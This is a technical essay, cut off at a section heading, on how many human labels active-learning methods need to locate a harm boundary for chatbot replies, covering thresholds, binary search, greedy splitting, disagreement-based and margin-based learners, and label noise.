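# How many labeled queries it takes to locate a harm boundary

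## What is being counted: queries, boundaries and errors

Active learning is the part of machine learning concerned with choosing which examples people should label. A team might have a million logged chatbot replies to sort into harmful or acceptable, but only enough money for 500 human judgments. It needs a rule that uses those 500 labels to classify the other 999,500 replies. The team could pick the 500 at random, or it could choose each reply based on the labels so far and skip those whose label it can already infer. Theorists study how many labels are enough to reach a given accuracy, and the minimum number that any method needs. For some kinds of harm, 500 labels are far more than the team needs, and for others they are far too few.

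### Judgments about outputs, behavior on inputs

A chatbot's harm boundary can be defined over its outputs or its inputs. An output boundary separates replies that people would call harmful from other replies. To locate it, the team shows a reviewer a fixed piece of text and records the answer. An input boundary separates prompts that lead the chatbot to produce harmful replies from other prompts. Locating it requires a kind of query called a probe, in which the team runs the chatbot on a prompt and judges the reply.

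The two lines can move separately. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that a model update cut undesired replies in mental-health conversations by 65 to 80%, measured against the company's written guides to good and bad replies. The update changed the model's behavior without requiring a change in the standard for judging it. After such an update, human labels on old replies are still valid, but an earlier map of dangerous prompts is out of date.

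The cost of a label also varies. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers $416 to judge 5,000 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants, or 8.3 cents per comment. Several people judged some of the comments, so the money bought about 8,150 judgments at roughly five cents each. Labels from the language model GPT-5.2 cost a tenth of a cent. At those prices, labeling a million items would cost about $83,000 with people and $1,000 with the model, but the model's labels locate the model's own boundary, and measuring how far it is from people's boundary requires human labels. TikTok comments are also cheap to judge because they are short. The median comment in the collection had 14 words, and workers needed about ten seconds for each. Expert review is far more expensive per query, as when OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists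 review more than 1,800 replies about serious mental-health situations.

Each probe takes one run of the system and one judgment of the output, and the result depends partly on chance because a chatbot can respond differently to the same prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore assign each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled output shows the behavior being tested. They found many prompts with a probability above zero but below 1%. At 1%, a single probe misses the behavior 99 times out of 100, and it takes about 300 runs of that prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Jones and colleagues avoided most of these runs by computing the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, though they note that this may not match the real chance of a useful answer. The search method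 in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) targets prompts that the model passes about half the time, which is one way to define a boundary when the behavior is random.

### Items, labels and candidate boundaries

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) defines the problem formally, and its definitions apply to moderation with little change. An item is here a single reply, and its label is either harmful (+1) or acceptable (−1). A classifier assigns a label to every possible item, and the harm boundary separates the items it labels harmful from the rest. The hypothesis class is the set of candidate boundaries the learner can choose from, fixed before the first query. For example, if a toxicity scorer has already given every reply a score between 0 and 1, the class might consist of all rules that label a reply harmful when its score is at least t, with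 one rule for each value of t.

A classifier's error rate is the probability that it mislabels a randomly drawn item, and ε is the highest error rate the team will tolerate. With ε = 0.01, the team accepts up to 10,000 wrong labels in the million. Because a sample may be unrepresentative, no procedure that relies on samples can guarantee an error rate within ε. The team therefore sets a second tolerance, δ, for the probability that the finished classifier's error rate exceeds ε. With δ = 0.05, it accepts a one-in-twenty chance of this.

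The VC dimension d measures how flexible a hypothesis class is, and equals the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. For the toxicity threshold, d is 1. A threshold can put any single reply on either side, but given replies with scores of 0.3 and 0.7, no threshold makes the milder one harmful and the worse one acceptable. If each reply has two scores, such as toxicity and medical risk, and the boundary is a straight line, d is 3. Lines can split three replies that are not all in a row in all eight possible ways, but they cannot split any four replies in all sixteen. Rules that weight nine scores and compare the total with a cut-off have d = 10.

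Label complexity is the number of labels needed to reach ε with confidence 1 − δ. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, counts it as calls to a labeling oracle, so asking three reviewers about one reply is three queries. Hanneke and Yang study the worst-case version, the smallest n for which some algorithm, with at most n labels, produces a classifier ĥ satisfying

P( error(ĥ) − lowest error in the class > ε ) ≤ δ

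for every distribution of items and labels that the assumptions allow. If that number is 800 for the team's problem, then any method limited to 500 labels has some arrangement of replies on which it fails more often than δ permits. The actual million replies may be kinder than that.

The subtraction in the formula matters only when no candidate is perfect. In the realizable case, some boundary in the class matches every label, so the lowest error is zero and ε is the share of items the classifier gets wrong. In the agnostic case, such a boundary may not exist. The best candidate has an error rate ν, and ε is the classifier's error rate minus ν. When ν is above zero, it is often because the class is too simple (the toxicity score is wrong on sarcastic replies, for example) or because reviewers disagree about the same reply.

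### The price of labeling at random

Passive learning, which labels randomly drawn items, is the benchmark for more sophisticated schemes. In the realizable case it takes about d/ε labels. The 1/ε arises because random labels expose a candidate boundary that is wrong on a share ε of replies only about once in 1/ε draws. The d reflects how many different ways a flexible class can be wrong. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives the exact order as (d + log(1/δ))/ε, which no passive learner can improve on by more than a constant factor. For the nine-score rule with d = 10 and ε = 0.01, d/ε is 1,000 labels. Requiring 95% confidence adds about 3 to d, which raises the figure to 1,300.

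For the agnostic case, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled how the count depends on ν. After n random labels the best achievable excess error is, up to constants,

√( ν(d + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n.

Ignoring the log term, getting the square root down to ε takes n = dν/ε², getting the other term down to ε takes n = d/ε, and the sum is d(ν + ε)/ε². *Active Learning in the PAC Setting*, a tutorial by Zhang (2017), has the same expression, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01 as before, and a best rule that is wrong on 10% of replies (ν = 0.1), the count becomes 10 × 0.11 / 0.0001 = 11,000 labels, eleven times the noiseless figure. The increase comes from the dν/ε² term, where ε is squared. The learner now has to tell a rule with 10% error from one with 11%, and a single contradicting label no longer rules anything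 out.

With 500 random labels, the same formulas give the team an error of about 2% in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, the excess error is about 5.6%, on top of the unavoidable 10%. These figures show how the label count grows and are not estimates for a particular project. The bound that Mathiasen and colleagues prove has a leading constant of 200 million, which surely reflects their proof technique more than the number of labels the problem requires.

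In the realizable case, choosing the queries can save nearly all of the labels, as with binary search for a threshold, or almost none, depending on a quantity called the star number. With noise, there is always some saving. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that for every hypothesis class, the leading term of the optimal query count is the passive one multiplied by a factor proportional to ν. At ν = 0.1, that suggests roughly a tenfold cut in the leading term, ignoring constants.

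### Real replies and invented ones

So far the team has chosen among replies that its chatbot produced, which theorists call pool-based active learning. A learner could also write new replies for the reviewer to judge, such as one halfway between a known harmful reply and a known acceptable one. This is called membership query synthesis, and the extra freedom sometimes drastically changes the number of queries needed.

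Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare learners confined to a pool with learners that can invent items, assuming noiseless labels. For straight-line boundaries in a plane, a learner confined to a pool needs about 1/ε labels in the worst case, no better than random labeling, while one that can invent items needs about log(1/ε). A pool is hard when, for example, a hundred replies plotted by two scores lie along a bulging curve, so that a straight line can cut any one of them off from the other ninety-nine. If at most one is harmful, each answer of "acceptable" clears only that reply, and the learner may have to ask about nearly all of them. A learner free to ask about points off the curve can rule out many lines with one answer and close in on the right one much as a binary search would. Wang and Dughmi also show that invented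 queries do not bring the count down to log(1/ε) when the harmful items form an interval on a single scale and that interval may be arbitrarily narrow.

Invented items can be unnatural or hard to interpret, a long-known practical drawback that Wang and Dughmi also mention. A point halfway between two replies in a space of scores may not correspond to any sentence that a person could read and judge. The learner also still needs real samples, because ε refers to the replies that users actually get. Without samples, all of those replies could lie in a region the learner never queried.

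Language models have made it easier to invent readable items. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey, describes a shift from selecting examples from a fixed pool to generating new ones on demand. Invented queries are a natural way to study the boundary in the system's behavior anyway, since anyone can type any prompt into a chatbot. Jones and colleagues had a language model write their test prompts, 100,000 from each instruction they gave it.

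### What the count leaves out

A label complexity bound doesn't count unlabeled items. Hanneke and Yang assume an inexhaustible supply of them because unlabeled data are usually cheap and abundant, and they expect their own methods to use a very large number. This assumption is mostly reasonable for the team, since the million replies are already on disk and only the judgments cost money. But some algorithms could need more replies than the team has. One in Zhang's tutorial draws on the order of d/ε² unlabeled items in its final phase. With d = 10, that is about 100,000 replies at ε = 0.01, but about ten million at ε = 0.001, ten times the team's supply.

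A more serious omission comes from defining error as an average over items, which gives every mistake the same weight. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 100 messages in a million. Suppose the replies to those 100 messages are the only dangerous ones in the team's pool of a million. A classifier that calls everything acceptable then has an error rate of 0.01%, a hundredth of the ε = 0.01 limit, but misses all 100. A random sample of 500 replies has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. To guarantee that the classifier misses at most ten, the team would need ε = 0.00001. At d = 10, the passive benchmark d/ε is then a million labels, one for every reply in the pool.

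Harms this rare occur in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. Jones and colleagues point out that safety evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions of requests a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million requests will almost certainly not appear in a test of a thousand prompts, but it will happen about a hundred times in a billion requests.

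One remedy is to measure error on a different population. OpenAI runs separate tests on conversations selected because they are likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rates there do not represent average traffic. With such a test set, the team's ε would refer to hard cases, where a missed harm is a noticeable share of the total. But finding the hard cases also takes queries.

Ten cases cover the range of answers to the team's question. Four differ mainly in the type of boundary: a single severity threshold, a linear classifier on text embeddings, a small pocket of harm inside acceptable behavior, and the more flexible boundaries of neural networks and decision trees. Two others concern how much each answer reveals, which falls when annotators disagree and can rise when questions ask for more than a yes or no. The last four cover practice: simulated labeling of abusive comments, moderation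 systems at OpenAI and Google, probing a language model near its own boundary, and certifying what nobody probed.

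## A single severity threshold

The easiest harm boundary to locate is a cut-off on a single score. Suppose the team's toxicity scorer ranks the million replies from mildest to worst, and every reply above some unknown point in the ranking is harmful while every reply below it is acceptable. If a reviewer judges the reply at rank 500,000 acceptable, the 499,999 milder replies must be acceptable too, so the team doesn't need to have them labeled.

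### Ten labels instead of three thousand

Binary search uses this. The team queries the reply in the middle of the stretch that could still contain the cut-off, drops the half the answer rules out, and repeats. If the worst 30,000 replies are harmful, the cut-off is just above rank 970,000. The reviewer judges the first five replies, at ranks 500,000, 750,000, 875,000, 937,500 and 968,750, acceptable. The next four, at 984,375, 976,563, 972,656 and 970,703, are harmful, and the tenth, at 969,727, is acceptable. Fewer than 1,000 replies are then still in doubt, so a cut-off anywhere among them mislabels less than 0.1% of the pool.

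Each answer halves the range where the threshold could lie, so after k answers a share of 2⁻ᵏ of the original range remains. Reducing that share to ε takes log₂(1/ε) queries, rounded up, which is 10 for ε = 0.001. The number of queries doesn't depend on the tolerance δ, because the search involves no randomness.

A passive learner depends on luck. Suppose it labels n random replies and places the cut-off at the mildest one that the reviewer judged harmful. Its error exceeds ε only if all n draws miss the replies just above the true cut-off that make up a share ε of the pool. The probability of that is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−εn), and setting it equal to δ gives

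n = ln(1/δ) / ε.

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, that is about 3,000 labels. Placing the cut-off midway between the nearest acceptable and harmful replies would lower the two learners' counts to 9 and about 1,500.

Most of the saving comes from using each answer to choose the next query. If the team had to pick all its queries in advance, its best plan would be to space them evenly, which would take 999 labels to reach ε = 0.001. Binary search needs far fewer, but each query has to wait for the previous answer. As a compromise, the team can send out nine evenly spaced replies at a time. Each round shrinks the interval containing the threshold tenfold, so three rounds and 27 labels reach ε = 0.001.

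With ten more queries, the team can find the cut-off exactly. A ranking of a million replies has 1,000,001 possible cut-offs, and 20 answers are enough to distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If the ranking is right, the team needs no more queries when harmful replies are rare than when they are common, even if only 100 of the million are harmful.

### One bit per answer

No method can do much better than binary search. A sequence of k yes-or-no answers has at most 2ᵏ possible outcomes, and a learner that makes no random choices always draws the same conclusion from the same answers. It therefore needs 2ᵏ ≥ N, or k ≥ log₂ N, to tell N rules apart. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, uses this lower limit as the standard for a good method. Erion, Fatehi and colleagues (2018), in *Binary Classification*, explain the same limit in terms of information, since a label provides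 at most one bit and specifying one of N rules takes log₂ N bits.

The limit applies to more than label queries. In *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990) let the learner ask any yes-or-no question, such as whether the cut-off falls at an even-numbered rank. They proved that a learner that makes no random choices needs exactly log₂ N(ε) questions, rounded up, where N(ε) is the smallest number of candidates such that every possible boundary is within ε of one of them. For a threshold and ε = 0.001, about 500 evenly spaced cut-offs are enough, so the learner needs 9 questions. Binary search with a midpoint guess achieves this with ordinary labels. Allowing some risk of failure reduces the count only slightly. The lower bound of Kulkarni and colleagues is still 8 questions at δ = 0.05, and 7 for a learner that may fail half the time.

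### Eight draft policies

Many boundaries are not cut-offs on a score, but the same idea applies to any finite list of candidate rules. Suppose the company has eight draft content policies and knows that one of them matches its reviewers' judgments. By the log₂ limit, finding it may take three queries. Whether three are enough depends on which replies the company can ask about.

In the favorable case, the eight drafts differ in whether they allow insults aimed at politicians, drug dosages, and graphic violence in fiction, and they cover all eight combinations. A verdict on one reply insulting a politician eliminates four drafts, a verdict on a dosage reply eliminates two more, and a verdict on a violent story leaves one.

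In the unfavorable case, each draft forbids one topic that the other seven allow, such as advice on lock-picking or gambling tips. If the reviewer accepts a reply about lock-picking, the team can rule out only the lock-picking draft. It may need up to seven queries, or 4.4 on average if all eight drafts are equally likely. The gap between the two cases grows quickly with the number of drafts. With 1,024 drafts, the favorable case takes 10 queries, while the unfavorable one takes up to 1,023 and about 512 on average.

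A ranking is always a favorable case. Every candidate cut-off labels the mildest reply acceptable and the worst one harmful. Each step up the ranking flips the label from one more candidate, so at some reply half of them have flipped, and that reply splits the candidates evenly. Nowak makes this argument precise and extends it to unranked items. The argument still works if the team can move through the items in small steps, each flipping the labels from only a few rules, and if no rule gives nearly all the items the same label. The lock-picking list fails the second condition because every draft allows almost everything.

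### Greedy splitting

When a team doesn't know in advance which kind of list it has, a natural method is to query the reply that splits the remaining rules most evenly. For each unlabeled reply, the team counts how many remaining rules label it harmful and how many label it acceptable. It queries the reply whose smaller count is largest, deletes the rules that the answer contradicts, and counts again. On a ranked pool, this method is binary search. If some rules are more likely than others, the team adds up their probabilities instead of counting them.

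The guarantee for this method comes from Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*. Let |H| be the number of rules, all equally likely, and let Q* be the average number of labels that the best possible strategy needs. Greedy splitting then needs at most

4 Q* ln|H|

labels on average. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, sketch why a bound of this form should hold. Suppose some strategy can find the right rule in m queries, and imagine that every answer agrees with the majority of the remaining rules. Each answer then deletes only a minority. If every minority were much smaller than a share 1/m of the list, most rules would survive all m answers and the strategy could not have worked. So some item must split off a share of at least roughly 1/m, and the greedy method finds one at least that good. Deleting that share of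 the remaining rules again and again gets down to a single rule after about m ln|H| queries.

The guarantee is relative to the best strategy, which may itself be poor. In the lock-picking example, greedy splitting is as good as any other method, but it still has to check the drafts almost one by one. The bound can also be far too high. For a million replies on a single scale, it is about 1,100 labels, while greedy splitting needs only 20. The bound is useful for lists whose structure nobody has worked out. Price and Zhou give an example with N rules and a pool that contains N uninformative items and log₂ N informative ones. With 1,024 rules, a learner that picks at random among the disputed items makes about 90 queries before it reaches one of the ten informative items, whereas greedy splitting queries only the informative items and finishes in ten.

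Greedy splitting can need more queries than a strategy that plans ahead, because it chooses each query only by how many rules that query removes immediately. Dasgupta describes lists made up of several clusters of rules. Each cluster is easy to search, but the queries that identify the right cluster remove few rules at first. The difference can be large when some rules are much more likely than others. Dasgupta constructs such a list, with 41 rules, on which the best strategy averages fewer than three queries and the greedy one averages at least ten.

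Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019), in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation for Uniform Decision Tree*, tightened the analysis for equally likely rules by showing that the greedy method stays within a factor of order log|H| / log Q* of the best average. The guarantee is therefore tightest on lists where even the best strategy needs many queries. Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025), in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, allow queries to have different prices, which matters if a psychiatrist has to judge some replies and a crowdworker can judge others. Their method picks the query that eliminates the most candidates per dollar in expectation, and its average cost is at most 8(1 + ln|H|) times the optimum.

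In *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Set Cover*, Szyfelbein (2026) chooses queries in groups, each picked to break the list into much smaller pieces. This keeps the worst case below 3.65 log₂|H| times the optimum and the average below 7.3 log₂|H| times the optimum. Price and Zhou show that avoiding the logarithmic factor in general is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm that does so is unlikely to exist. The difficulty is computational, though, and for eight drafts a computer can compare every possible plan.

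### What the speed-up depends on

Ten labels are enough only if the team has replies near the cut-off to ask about, the reviewer answers correctly, and the ranking is right.

The supply of replies is rarely a problem. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) shows that only about a fraction ε of replies are worth querying in the last steps of the search, so the pool needs a few times 1/ε replies. A team starting from nothing could collect 3,000 unlabeled replies, as many as the passive learner has to label, and search them with 12 labels. If the cut-off lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the pool has no replies with scores in that range, the team can't locate it more precisely. This doesn't raise the error rate until users start getting replies with such scores.

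Wrong answers are more dangerous, because the search never returns to a half it has dropped. If the reviewer mistakenly judges the reply at rank 500,000 harmful and answers correctly from then on, the search ends just below that rank, and the team labels about 470,000 acceptable replies harmful. With a 5% chance of error on each query, all ten answers are right only 60% of the time. In practice, mistakes are most likely on borderline replies, which the search reaches late, when a mistake moves the cut-off only a little. Some versions of binary search tolerate wrong answers, but they need more queries.

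The assumption most likely to fail unnoticed is that every harmful reply ranks above every harmless one. Suppose that, besides the 30,000 most toxic replies, another 10,000 are harmful because they explain how to hide an eating disorder. Their wording is polite, so the toxicity scorer places them between ranks 200,000 and 210,000. The binary search described above never queries a reply in that range, so it gets the same ten answers, none of which contradicts the ranking, and produces the same cut-off. The team misses all 10,000 replies, and the error rate is at least 1%, ten times the tolerance.

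The result would be worse if the same 10,000 replies sat between ranks 495,000 and 505,000 instead. The first reply queried would be one of them and would be labeled harmful, so the search would move down to the lower edge of the group. The team would then label about 465,000 acceptable replies harmful.

The team could widen its hypothesis class to allow a harmful band in the middle of the scale, but finding a narrow band takes on the order of 1/ε labels, the same as random labeling. It could also keep the cut-off and check it on random replies, but showing with 95% confidence that the error is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 random labels with no mistakes, as many as the passive learner needed.

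## A linear classifier on text embeddings: bounds based on disagreement

A toxicity score doesn't distinguish polite advice on hiding an eating disorder from other polite text, but a text embedding often does. An embedding is a list of d numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The team can treat each reply as a point in d-dimensional space and look for a plane that separates the harmful replies from the acceptable ones.

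A rule of this kind is a linear classifier. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the reply harmful if the total is above zero. The boundary is the plane through the origin where the total is zero. To use a different cut-off, the team can append a constant 1 to every embedding and let its weight set the cut-off. The VC dimension of these planes is d, so a passive learner needs about d/ε labels if some plane classifies every reply correctly. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 labels, twenty times the team's budget of 500.

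Binary search doesn't carry over directly because the replies no longer form a ranking. Labeling one reply still tells us the labels of some others, but the geometry of the embeddings determines which ones.

### Asking only where the candidates disagree

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, proposed a simple rule for this situation: never pay for a label that the earlier answers already imply. Their method, which later researchers call CAL after its authors, keeps track of the version space, meaning all the planes that fit every answer so far. The region of disagreement contains the replies that at least two of those planes label differently. The method works as follows:

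1. Draw a reply at random from the pool.
2. If every plane in the version space gives it the same label, record that label without asking.
3. Otherwise, ask the reviewer and delete all planes that contradict the answer.
4. Stop when the region of disagreement holds less than a share ε of the replies, and use any surviving plane.

The stopping rule is safe because the correct plane is among those not yet ruled out. Any other remaining plane can differ from it only inside the region of disagreement, so that plane's error is at most the size of the region.

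With two numbers per reply, the whole process can be drawn on a circle. The boundary is a line through the origin, so only a reply's direction from the origin matters. Doubling both numbers, for example, doesn't move the reply across the line. Suppose the replies are spread evenly over all directions. Let w be the direction at right angles to the boundary that points into the harmful side. A reply is harmful if its direction is within 90° of w. The true w is 160°, which the team doesn't know.

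| Query | Direction of the reply | Answer | w must lie between | Replies still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130° | harmful | 40° and 220° | 100% |
| 2 | 220° | harmful | 130° and 220° | 50% |
| 3 | 90° | harmful | 130° and 180° | 28% |
| 4 | 260° | acceptable | 130° and 170° | 22% |
| 5 | 55° | acceptable | 145° and 170° | 14% |

After the second answer, the team can infer the label of a reply at 170° without querying it. The reply is within 90° of every w between 130° and 220°, so all the remaining lines label it harmful. On average, the team draws about twelve replies to find these five queries and infers the other seven labels. Finding a sixth query would take another seven draws.

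If some line fits every reply, the inferred labels are always right, because no answer rules out that line. Hsu (2010), in *Algorithms for Active Learning*, proves this by induction and concludes that CAL ends up with the same information as a learner that requested every label in the stream. CAL therefore never needs more labels than such a learner, whatever the distribution of the replies.

In higher dimensions nobody can list the surviving planes, but the team can still test whether a new reply is in dispute. A computer checks whether some plane fits all the earlier answers plus "harmful" for the new reply, and then whether some plane fits them plus "acceptable". If both planes exist, the reply is in dispute. Each check is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The same principle works with any type of classifier, as Hanneke (2014) points out in *Theory of Disagreement-Based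 Active Learning*, although the two checks may be much harder to compute.

### The disagreement coefficient

How many labels CAL saves depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks. In 2007 Steve Hanneke used a single number to measure this, the disagreement coefficient θ. Let h* be the best boundary, B(h*, r) the set of all boundaries that label at most a share r of replies differently from h*, and DIS the region of disagreement of a set of boundaries. Then θ is the largest value of

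P( DIS(B(h*, r)) ) / r

over all r above ε. The numerator is the share of replies in dispute when the team has narrowed its candidates to those with error at most r. A large θ means that the candidates are individually accurate but make their mistakes in different places, so that together they leave a lot of replies in dispute.

For a threshold on a single score, θ is 2. A cut-off with error r can be too high or too low, so the disputed replies make up a share r on each side of the true cut-off. Lines through the origin in the two-dimensional example also have θ = 2, because the boundary can only turn clockwise or anticlockwise.

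In d dimensions a plane can tilt in many more directions, and each tilt mislabels different replies. If the replies are spread uniformly over a sphere, θ lies between π√d/4 and π√d. At d = 100, for instance, about a quarter of all replies get different labels from different planes, even if we count only the planes that are wrong on at most 1% of replies.

Hsu derives a label count from θ by dividing the search into phases, each of which halves the disputed share. Suppose that share is currently p. By the definition of θ, it falls to p/2 once every surviving plane has an error of at most r = p/(2θ). A survivor with a larger error makes all its mistakes on disputed replies, so a randomly chosen disputed reply exposes it with a probability of at least r/p = 1/(2θ). The team therefore has a passive learning problem inside the disputed region, with 1/(2θ) as the tolerance, and the passive formula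 puts the cost at about 2θd labels, times a factor of order log θ. After log₂(1/ε) phases the disputed share is below ε. The total is roughly

θ · d · log(1/ε).

For a fixed θ, this bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, as binary search does. But at d = 100, θ may be as high as 31. If we ignore constants and the log θ factor, the bound is lower than passive learning's d/ε only when ε is below about 0.006. At ε = 0.01 it gives about 14,500 labels, compared with 10,000 for passive learning. CAL can't do worse than passive learning, so the bound is uninformative at that tolerance.

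If the embeddings of the first d replies don't all lie on a common plane through the origin, CAL has to ask about every one of them, because any way of labeling them matches some plane. Text embeddings often have 768 numbers or more. With 768, a team that can label only 500 replies would run out before CAL inferred a single label. The team could first compress the embeddings to 50 numbers, but the best plane in the compressed space might be wrong more often.

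### Querying near the current plane

CAL wastes labels because it treats all disputed replies alike. Labeling a reply far from the true boundary eliminates only the few surviving planes that are tilted in just the wrong direction, while labeling one close to the boundary can eliminate a large share of them. Hsu estimates that for replies spread uniformly over a sphere, this makes CAL use about √d times as many labels as necessary.

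Margin-based active learning avoids this by querying only near the learner's current plane. Balcan, Broder and Zhang proposed it in 2007 for evenly spread data, and *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) extended the analysis to a much wider class of distributions. The learner gets labels for a random batch and fits any plane that agrees with them. It then draws more replies, discards those farther than b from the plane, and asks about the rest until it has a number of new labels proportional to d. It refits the plane to all the labels, halves b, and repeats for about log₂(1/ε) rounds.

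Throwing replies away is safe because of a geometric fact that Balcan and Long prove. If two planes meet at an angle α, nearly all the replies they label differently lie in a band around either plane, and the width of the band is proportional to α. The share of replies inside the band is also proportional to α, and so is the error the learner wants to halve. To halve it, the learner only has to reach some fixed error rate within the band, such as one in ten, and this rate doesn't depend on d. CAL needed a rate of 1/(2θ) within its region, which gets stricter as √d grows. Each round of the margin-based method therefore takes on the order of d labels, and the total is of order

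(d + log(1/δ) + log log(1/ε)) · log(1/ε).

Balcan and Long also show that any active learner needs on the order of d·log(1/ε) labels for this class of distributions, so little further improvement is possible. With d = 100, again leaving out constants and the terms in δ, the three counts compare as follows.

| ε | Random labels | Bound for CAL | Margin-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 14,500 | 460 |
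| 0.001 | 100,000 | 21,700 | 690 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 28,900 | 920 |

By this rough measure, the margin-based learner would reach ε = 0.01 within the team's 500 labels. At 768 dimensions it would need about 3,500 labels. It also has to look through about d/ε unlabeled replies. For d = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 100,000 replies, which the team's pool can supply.

The guarantee holds for log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm and therefore a single hump and tails that thin out at least exponentially. Examples include Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions over any convex shape. The replies must also be centered at the origin, but their spread can be uneven because the learner can rescale the data. Balcan and Long show that the result still holds for small departures from log-concavity, including some mixtures of two clusters whose centers are close together.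 If the distribution is far from log-concave, the band may miss many of the current plane's mistakes, and the learner won't detect this. CAL doesn't have this weakness, because its inferences are valid for any distribution.

### When a single answer may be wrong

Both methods delete a plane as soon as one answer contradicts it. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the reviewer wrongly judges the reply at 220° acceptable on the second query. CAL then deletes every w between 130° and 220°, including the true one at 160°. The later answers, all correct, push the estimate up toward 130°, where it stays. The team's boundary is 30° off and mislabels 17% of the replies.

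Later answers cannot reveal the mistake. CAL queries only replies for which either answer would fit some surviving line, so some line always fits the labels it has collected, even when no line fits all of the reviewer's judgments. Hsu calls the assumption of a perfect boundary a potential "self-fulfilling delusion". Passive learning would reveal the mistake, because the labels on randomly chosen replies would eventually contradict every line.

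Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, introduced A² (for "agnostic active"), the first method that works with any kind of noise. A² also queries random replies from the region of disagreement, but it evaluates planes on batches of answers. For each surviving plane, it computes a range that very probably contains the plane's true error rate on the disputed replies. It deletes a plane only if the bottom of its range is above the top of another plane's range. Suppose each range extends ten percentage points either side of the observed error rate. A plane that contradicts 25% of the answers has a range of 15 to 35%, and one that contradicts 3% has a range of 0 to 13%, so A² deletes the worse plane. If the worse plane had contradicted only 20%, A² would keep both and enlarge the batch.

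When the disputed share has halved, A² starts a new round on the smaller region. It can ignore the replies on which all surviving classifiers agree, since any mistakes there add equally to their error rates. It stops when the remaining uncertainty about error rates, multiplied by the disputed share, is at most ε.

Balcan and colleagues show that A² never needs much more than twice the labels of a passive learner that relies on the same error ranges. They guarantee a large saving only under much narrower conditions. For thresholds, A² needs only slightly more than log(1/ε) labels if the best threshold's error rate ν is below ε/16. For planes and uniformly spread replies, ν has to be below ε/(16√d), and the count is of order d²·log d·log(1/ε). With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that allows about 60 wrong labels in the pool of a million. For the same d, and ignoring constants, the bound is lower than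 d/ε only when ε is below about 0.0003, which allows fewer than two wrong labels in a million.

These limits come partly from the early analysis. Balcan and Long combine their own estimate of θ with a later algorithm and get a label count of about d^1.5 · (log²(1/ε) + ν²/ε²) for log-concave data, up to logarithmic factors. Noise then has little effect until ν is well above ε, when the ν²/ε² term becomes the larger of the two.

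### Choosing the most informative reply

Like CAL, A² picks disputed replies at random, and Price and Zhou criticize the whole family of methods for this. In their example with N uninformative items and log₂ N informative ones, random picking takes on the order of N/log N queries to reach an informative item. With about a million rules, that is roughly 50,000 queries, when twenty would be enough.

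Disagreement-based methods can be defended as close to optimal for the worst possible pool. If the pool held only the uninformative items, each of which singles out one rule, every method would need nearly as many queries as they do. Price and Zhou reply that the learner can see the unlabeled pool and should use any informative items in it. Greedy splitting does so, but it is vulnerable to wrong answers. A single wrong answer permanently eliminates the right rule, and because the method's queries are predictable, a few well-placed wrong labels can make it fail.

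Their algorithm fixes both problems. It gives every rule an initial weight of 1 and scores each item by the total weight of the rules in the minority on that item. It then picks a query at random from the high-scoring items, so that the noise can't be concentrated on one predictable choice. After each answer, it multiplies the weight of every rule that the answer contradicts by about 0.82. A rule therefore keeps most of its weight after one contrary answer, but only about 14% after ten.

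When a group of nearly identical rules holds most of the weight, the remaining rules have too little weight to influence the choice of queries, even if the correct rule is among them. The algorithm therefore halves the group's weight when it scores the items, so that it keeps testing the group against the alternatives.

Price and Zhou prove that if the best possible method needs m* queries, theirs needs at most about

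(m* + log(1/δ)) · log(N/δ),

where N is now the number of rules needed to approximate every rule in the class to within the noise rate. The tolerance ε must be at least a constant multiple of that noise rate, and m* refers to a version of the problem in which noise and tolerance differ by constant factors. As with greedy splitting, the logarithmic overhead is NP-hard to avoid in general.

For a list of a thousand draft policies, this is a strong guarantee, since log N is about 7. It is weak for planes in 100 dimensions, because approximating them all to within 1% takes on the order of 100¹⁰⁰ planes, which makes log N about 460. The best method also needs around 460 queries, so the product of the two is over 200,000, compared with 10,000 random labels. The running time also grows with the number of rules, so a direct implementation is infeasible. The analysis assumes that the learner knows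 the distribution of items and can query any of them, so Price and Zhou leave open how well the result applies to a finite pool.

### Which assumptions text embeddings break

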